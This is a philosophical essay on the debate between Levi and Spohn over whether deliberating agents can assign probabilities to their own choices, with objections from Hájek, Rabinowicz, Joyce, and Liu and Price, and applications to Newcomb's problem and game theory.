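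This is a good answer to the demand that Anna consider the bet on its own. But it also casts doubt on whether the bets in the table measure a probability, because her willingness to pay the full prize follows from her preference for the concert, whatever she expects herself to do. Levi says that if there is a betting rate during deliberation, it does not reveal how probable the agent thinks the act is.

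Ties raise a related problem. Suppose a play is also worth 10, and Anna may bet on the concert or on the play, but not on both. Rabinowicz points out that she should be just as willing to bet on the concert and go to it as to bet on the play and go to that, even at full price. By Levi's reasoning, her betting rates for the concert and the play would both be 1, which is incoherent because she cannot go to both.

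Levi replies that no rational agent would pay the full prize for both bets, and that only the rate for "concert or play" is fixed, at 1. But in Rabinowicz's example the agent can't take both bets. Levi doesn't explain why paying the full prize for one bet reveals a probability when the concert is the best option but not when it ties with another. As Rabinowicz notes, this problem could be turned into a shorter argument for the strong thesis without using the weak thesis. It could equally be a reason to stop equating act probabilities with betting rates.

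### Whether rational choice becomes vacuous

Hájek also doubts Levi's final step, because someone who is certain of choosing the red wine can still choose the white. So in the ordinary sense of "available", the film remains available to Anna even if she is certain that she won't go, and the principles of rational choice can still rule it out. Levi needs a sense in which an act is available only if it is compatible with the agent's beliefs. Rabinowicz accepts this sense for the sake of argument but calls it controversial. He cites Erik Carlson for a milder view, that an act is not an option if the agent believes she would not do it even if she deliberated about it.

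Levi's restriction makes some sense, since deliberating about something one is sure not to do seems pointless. But in his argument, Anna becomes certain by comparing the concert with the film, and it would be odd if the result of that comparison showed that she had had nothing to compare.

Hájek also points out that an agent can be certain she will choose rationally before she has worked out which option is rational. Until then, the inadmissible options remain serious possibilities for her. If she is so rational that she sees the answer immediately, she doesn't need to deliberate, and the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

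He adds that rational agents need not be certain of their own rationality, since their evidence may suggest otherwise. This makes Levi's argument look suspect, though it doesn't refute it directly, because Levi derives the certainty from the bets rather than assuming it. If Anna has often chosen the worse of two outings out of laziness, it is easier to believe that the betting method fails to measure her confidence than that she must be certain of choosing the better one tonight.

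### Whether a probability has to be a betting rate

In 2007 Levi said that his argument had always depended on equating probability with betting rate, though he had not made this explicit in his earlier papers. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the act probabilities that he dismisses as useless.

Hájek rejects the equation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about it. Bets on one's own choices also interfere with those choices. This is a persuasive objection to measuring every probability by bets, and Rabinowicz draws the same conclusion from his version of Spohn's argument.

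Hájek adds that Levi abandons the equation elsewhere. According to a well-known argument, people who revise their probabilities in the wrong way will accept a series of bets that they consider individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. Levi replied in 1988 that they would see the loss coming and refuse some of the bets. Hájek objects that they would then be refusing bets at their own betting rates. Levi could perhaps answer that foreseeing the loss changes the rates, since he holds that betting rates depend on the agent's situation and information.

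Rabinowicz tries to preserve some connection between act probabilities and betting. Suppose Anna can commit to a bet on going to the concert with no idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it. The commitment then gives her no new reason to go or to stay away. Let her probability of going be 0.7 and the prize 10. At a price of 7, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At a price of 6, buying is worth 1 and selling is worth −1. If she judges a commitment by the lower of the two values, a rule that Rabinowicz takes from Gärdenfors and Sahlin, she will accept it only when the price is 7. The ratio of price to prize then equals her probability.

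Rabinowicz admits that agents rarely know so little about which side they will have to take, so the method has little practical use. He also notes that an agent following Levi's own rule for choice under uncertainty would refuse the commitment, because she might lose by it.

A further difficulty is that the calculation uses Anna's 0.7 to value the commitment, a kind of use that Levi disputes. If she chooses the commitment and the outing together, as in his table, committing at a price of 7 and going to the concert could leave her with only 7 if she has to sell, whereas refusing the commitment and going is worth 10. She would therefore be willing to commit herself only at the full price of 10, where she neither gains nor loses by going, so her betting rate is again 1.

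In a 2002 paper on Levi, James Joyce accepted that ordinary wagers cannot reveal act probabilities, but said this shows "only that they are difficult to measure" (quoted by Liu and Price). He thought an agent's beliefs about her own decisions were self-fulfilling. As the concert comes to look better to Anna, she becomes more confident that she is deciding to go, and this confidence helps bring the decision about, so each increase in confidence provides evidence for itself. Joyce agreed that she must never reason "I am likely to go, so I should go". But he thought that beliefs about decisions were needed to explain how deliberation causes action, and that anyone with probabilities for her decisions will also have probabilities for the acts they lead to.

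Liu and Price think much of this disagreement is about words. Ramsey's theory defines an agent's credences, or degrees of belief, by her observed choices among gambles. A further bet on whether she will accept a gamble adds a reward for accepting or refusing it, so her response shows what she prefers but not how likely she thinks she is to accept. In this sense of "credence", she has no credence about her present choice.

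The theory is easy to extend, however. If Anna's phone predicts her behaviour from her past choices, we could count its predictions as credences of the combined Anna-phone system. Joyce makes a subtler change: he counts intentions as partly beliefs, while Ramsey and Levi do not. Liu and Price find little other difference between Joyce's view and theirs, since Joyce also says that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

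In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), the same two philosophers answer the complaint that act probabilities would have to vanish when deliberation begins. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it and is now thinking over new evidence. She remembers the figure, but it would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident. Whether we call it her credence is partly a matter of choice. Likewise, a deliberating agent may remember an earlier forecast of her choice without relying on it now.

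Liu and Price also give a deeper reason, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. A guest at a bed and breakfast who is asked "Will you have toast today?" normally answers by deciding whether to have toast. If she looked for evidence about her own habits instead, she would be answering a different question. Liu and Price think deliberating excludes this search for evidence, at least if an agent is someone who takes responsibility for what she decides.

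Their diagnosis fits Levi and Hájek well, since the two mean different things by "probability". But it doesn't settle whether agents should ever use evidence about their own choices while making them. Whatever we call a credence, the assassin in Murder Lesion still has to decide whether an inclination to shoot is a reason to expect to miss.

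## What each concluded about theories of choice, and how each came to be cited

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known case in which theories of choice conflict. Anna can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Earlier, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The predictor is nearly always right, but Anna's choice cannot change what is in the box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because she gets $1,000 more that way whatever the opaque box contains. On the usual reading, Jeffrey's theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

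### Levi's objection to the problem

Levi takes the predictor's success to be a matter of how probable each choice is given the prediction. If the predictor expected Anna to take one box, the probability that she will do so is, say, 0.99. But to compare her options she needs the reverse, the probability of the prediction given her choice. To work that out she must start with some probability q that the predictor expected her to take one box:

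P(one box predicted given one box taken) = 0.99q / [0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)].

If q is 0.5, the result is 0.99. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If q is 0.000001, the result is about 0.0001, so taking one box is worth about $99 and taking both is worth $1,000.

The denominator in the formula is Anna's probability of taking one box, which is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. Any value of q therefore involves an act probability. Levi concludes that if deliberation crowds out prediction, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, so it is not a case where causal decision theory conflicts with its rivals.

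Levi's strong thesis also excludes the one-boxer's possible reply that the exact value of q hardly matters. According to this reply, Anna only has to rule out the extremes, because one box has the higher expected value whenever q is between about 0.00001 and 0.99999. Levi allows an agent to have a set of probability functions instead of a single one, but he says the set should be empty for the agent's current options.

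His starting point is easier to dispute. Spohn describes the predictor's success the other way round, as a very high probability that the predictor foresaw you taking one box, given that you take it. This gives Anna the 0.99 she needs without a value for q. Rabinowicz points out more generally that agents can have probabilities for consequences given their acts without having probabilities for the acts themselves, and notes that Spohn suggested this in 1978.

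Levi could answer that anyone who knows how often one-boxers were correctly predicted will probably also know how often predictions of one-boxing came true. If both figures are 99%, and the same holds for two-boxing, the probability of taking one box must be 0.5. This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that Anna has both kinds of information, which the problem doesn't require.

### Which theories survive

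Levi concludes that his thesis counts against both Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory, insofar as they conflict with each other. The theories he accepts evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, as Fishburn's does. He treats Savage's theory as the special case in which the states are independent of the acts.

Levi also defends Savage against Jeffrey's objection to dividing the world into acts, states and consequences. He holds that all three are propositions, and that the division only determines which get probabilities and utilities in a given problem. The same proposition can describe an act in one problem and a state in another.

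Jeffrey's theory may be easier to repair than this suggests. Rabinowicz thinks an evidential theory could leave out act probabilities, and he quotes Jeffrey's later view that probabilistic judgment "may assign values to some propositions, none to others". The drawback is that Jeffrey derives probabilities from a preference ranking of propositions, so serious gaps in the probabilities require gaps in the ranking. Levi agrees that the thesis doesn't rule out theories like Fishburn's and Savage's, but he thinks it matters because it rules out some of their rivals.

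Levi asks causal decision theorists who say they accept his thesis "why all the fuss?" if they make the same recommendations as Savage. Spohn would answer that Savage was already a causal decision theorist, and that the position needed a name only once Jeffrey had offered an alternative. Part of the disagreement is therefore about labels. Levi associates causal decision theory with cases in which causal and probabilistic independence supposedly differ, and he denies that there are any. For Spohn, the aim of causal decision theory is to find a model in which the two coincide.

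Levi thinks the thesis also affects game theory, which often assumes common knowledge that all players are rational. A player who knows she is rational, and can work out what rationality requires, knows which acts she will not choose, which violates the weak thesis. Rabinowicz follows Frederic Schick in weakening the assumption. Under the weaker assumption, each player believes the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on, but nobody has to believe in their own rationality.

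He has no such remedy for Robert Aumann's 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium, in which each player assigns probabilities to her own acts. He concedes that the strong thesis may have serious consequences here.

Levi's thesis also has a consequence for choices made in sequence. A theorist can draw such a problem as a tree with a choice at each fork, or list every complete plan as a single option. Levi says his thesis rules out treating the two descriptions as equivalent, as many theorists do. Presumably this is because an agent at the first fork can predict her later choices, while an agent who picks from the list is choosing all of them now. The economist Peter Hammond used the equivalence to argue that rational agents must be able to rank all their options. Levi thinks a rational agent with conflicting values may be unable to do so, and his thesis helps him resist Hammond's conclusion.

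Rabinowicz also mentions the absent-minded driver, a case that is awkward for Levi and Spohn. The driver passes identical exits and can't remember whether one has already gone by. To decide whether to turn off here, the driver needs to estimate what they will do at any later exit. But they will have exactly the same beliefs and preferences there, so the estimate also applies to the present choice. Allowing probabilities for later acts but not for present ones therefore doesn't help.

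### Acts without causes

Spohn has remained a causal decision theorist. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, a talk he gave late in his career, he says that excluding act probabilities is what characterises causal decision theory. The two are connected because acts have no causes within the agent's decision model.

Spohn derives this using causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has probabilities conditional on its direct causes. If a model of the assassin in Murder Lesion had an arrow from the lesion to shooting, it would have to include the probability of shooting given the lesion, 0.7. Spohn's principle excludes non-trivial probabilities for acts, so the model can't contain that arrow.

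The computer scientist Judea Pearl reaches the same kind of model by starting instead with an observer's graph, deleting every arrow that leads to an act, and dropping the corresponding probabilities. He calls the result a mutilated graph. An observer multiplies 0.3 by 0.7 to get a probability of 0.21 that the assassin has the lesion and shoots. In the assassin's own graph, only the 0.3 probability of the lesion remains, and it is the same whether the assassin shoots or refrains. Similarly, the prediction in Newcomb's problem becomes independent of Anna's choice, so she should take both boxes.

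This derivation relies on both the principle and Spohn's definition of direct causal dependence in terms of probabilities. Under that definition, if an act has no probabilities, there is nothing for an arrow to represent. Someone with a different view of causation could draw the arrow without assigning the act a probability. In the talk, Spohn acknowledges that people may contest this step.

He accepts that an observer can explain Anna's choice causally, by her beliefs and desires or by the physical states underlying them. But he holds that acts are uncaused from the perspective of an agent deciding what to do, and in the talk he bases an account of free will on this difference between the two perspectives.

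### Spohn's move from two boxes to one

Spohn was an "ardent two-boxer" on Newcomb's problem from 1976. Two-boxers usually explain why they end up with less money by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people. By 2012 Spohn thought this answer was self-pitying and wrong, and he argued that a causal decision theorist should take one box.

He introduces the argument with a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist will pay Anna $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner detects whether she has the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks. If Anna leaves the decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink, so she cannot intend the night before to drink. But if she firmly decides before midnight to drink, that decision causes both the scanner's reading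 and her drinking. Deciding to drink is then better, because $10,000 is worth more to her than avoiding a few hours of illness.

Spohn suggests that Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with Anna's decision causing both the prediction and her choice. If deciding to take one box makes the predictor likely to foresee that choice, she should decide to take one box.

Spohn distinguishes this from an earlier proposal by Ellery Eells, in which some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision. The difference shows in two imaginary cases where smoking itself is harmless. In the first, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. People with the desire may as well smoke, because abstaining won't remove the gene. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer, so a rational person should not have it, and so should not smoke. Eells's version of Newcomb's problem is like the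 first case, and in that version Spohn agrees that Anna should take both boxes.

Spohn calls a model that includes the decision as a variable "reflexive". To turn it into an ordinary decision model, he removes the decision and draws an arrow from the choice to the prediction, although the prediction came first. He draws the arrow because the removed decision causes both the choice and the prediction, so it does not represent backward causation. With the 99% figures, the expected value in the ordinary model is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. This model contains no unconditional probability for the prediction, so Levi's objection does not apply to it.

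Anna seems to decide only when she is standing in front of the boxes, which is a difficulty for Spohn. He replies that she may have been committed to one box all along without having thought about it, much as most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this reply may be the weak part of his account. If Anna was undecided when the predictor acted, his own theory still recommends taking both boxes. His argument works much better for the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision.

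These models also show what Spohn means by calling his attitude to the principle "a bit more sophisticated" than before. The reflexive model has probabilities for everything, including the agent's present decision and the act it leads to. When Spohn removes the decision, he also removes the probabilities for that act. The remaining model satisfies the principle and contains all the agent needs to find the best option. The reflexive model adds only her belief about which decision situation she is in, and whatever follows from that belief.

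In the reflexive model, the agent is certain of her present beliefs and desires, and any act that would be irrational given them has probability 0. She is therefore certain that she will not choose an inferior option. Levi adopted the strong thesis to avoid this result because, under the weak thesis, her certainty would mean that the inferior options were not available to her. Spohn can accept the result because the ordinary model still includes all the options and compares them. So his later position conflicts with the weak thesis, which Levi's argument requires.

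In his talk, Spohn says that parsimony was always his main reason for the principle, and that he has never seen a rule that uses the probabilities of acts to determine which are best. He overlooks Joyce's treatment of Murder Lesion, which comes close to being such a rule.

### Who held which view first

Spohn said that almost everyone already followed the principle, and he thought his objection to Jeffrey's theory also lay behind Joseph Sneed's 1966 criticism of it. Liu (2013), in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities*, finds a hint of the principle in Savage, who imagined a man called Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his money. In the simplest version of the case, Jones takes what he likes best, without using probabilities. Ledwig credits Spohn with making explicit a principle that others also used.

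Spohn dates his statement of the principle to 1976, the year of his dissertation. The journal received his paper on 2 September of that year. His 1978 book has a section called "Wahrscheinlichkeiten für Handlungen" ("probabilities for acts"). Later writers mostly cite the paper, perhaps because the book is in German.

Levi came to the strong thesis later. Rabinowicz finds the weak thesis in Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) and the strong one in papers of 1989 and 1991, both of which Levi reprinted in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997). Levi thanks Spohn and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld for having "pushed" him to conclude that agents should not assign probabilities to their options. The weak thesis is older than either man's work. Rabinowicz lists versions by the economist G. L. S. Shackle in 1958 and by several philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s, including Jeffrey.

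The slogan is Levi's, but its date is less clear. Spohn cites *Hard Choices* for it. Rabinowicz traces it to pages ix and 81 of the 1997 collection, and finds a variant on page 32: "To be an agent crowds out being a predictor". Page 32 is in the 1989 paper and page 81 is in the 1991 paper, so the variant probably dates from 1989 and the slogan from 1991, although Levi changed the second paper slightly when he reprinted it. *Hard Choices* is therefore probably too early a source, at least for the slogan as a statement of the strong thesis.

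### What later writers cite them for

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, divides the credit most carefully of the later writers. He attributes to Levi the claim that deliberating agents do not know what they will choose, and to Spohn the claim that they should not assign probabilities to their choices. He says Levi then supported Spohn's claim as a natural extension of Levi's own claim, which fits the dates.

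Gaifman derives both claims from a rule against circular reasoning: an agent's reasons for choosing an act must not refer to her choosing it, unless she wants the choice to convey something to other people. In one of his examples, Eve is deciding whether to lend Clive money. Cassandra, an excellent judge of people, warns her that Clive will probably not keep his promise to repay it with interest, but adds that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve combines her own probabilities with Cassandra's, giving Cassandra's a weight of 0.8. On Gaifman's figures, lending then has an expected utility of −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's second prediction. If that reduces Cassandra's weight to 0.7, lending has an expected utility of 0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending would confirm the prediction, raise Cassandra's weight again and give Eve a reason to refuse.

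Gaifman concludes that Eve cannot use the prediction of her choice as evidence while she is choosing. He adds that probabilities for choices are harmless as long as they do not affect the deliberation, so his argument supports a ban on using act probabilities but not on having them.

Liu quotes Spohn's wording from 1977 and describes Levi as "largely in agreement" with it. Liu uses the principle against models of games that give each player prior probabilities for everyone's acts, including the player's own. He argues that a theorist looking at the game from outside can have such probabilities, but the players cannot. Liu is less precise about what each man held. His version excludes probabilities for players' "own future actions", which, taken literally, is wider than Levi's thesis. He also refers to both men when he argues that the betting rate for an act must be 0 or 1. That is close to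 Levi's result, but Spohn argued that there is no such rate.

Most other writers cite the two together without distinguishing them. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) contrasts Spohn and Levi, who "argue that we cannot assign such probabilities", with Joyce and Hájek. Hájek lists them with Gilboa, Price and Louise as defenders of the thesis that agents cannot rationally have credences for their options. Liu and Price cite both under Levi's slogan, although their own argument goes back to Ramsey.

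Some of these descriptions are too strong. In a 2018 preprint, Liu and Price write that some authors, following Spohn and Levi, claim that act credences are "incoherent". Levi had already rejected that description when Rabinowicz used it. Levi's betting argument reaches a contradiction only with additional assumptions. One is that the principles of rational choice sometimes rule an option out, and Levi grants that his argument does not show that rejecting this assumption would be incoherent. Spohn's principle is even further from a charge of incoherence, because it concerns what belongs in a model.

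The idea has no settled name. Spohn calls it the "NoPA principle", short for "no probabilities for acts", and Ledwig uses the long form. Liu writes of "no probability for self-action". Hájek's acronym is DARC, which Spohn considers malicious. Liu and Price turned it into the title *Heart of DARCness*. Gaifman mentions "Spohn's injunction", but the name "Spohn's principle" does not seem to have caught on. Many writers use Levi's slogan, even when citing Spohn's 1977 paper.
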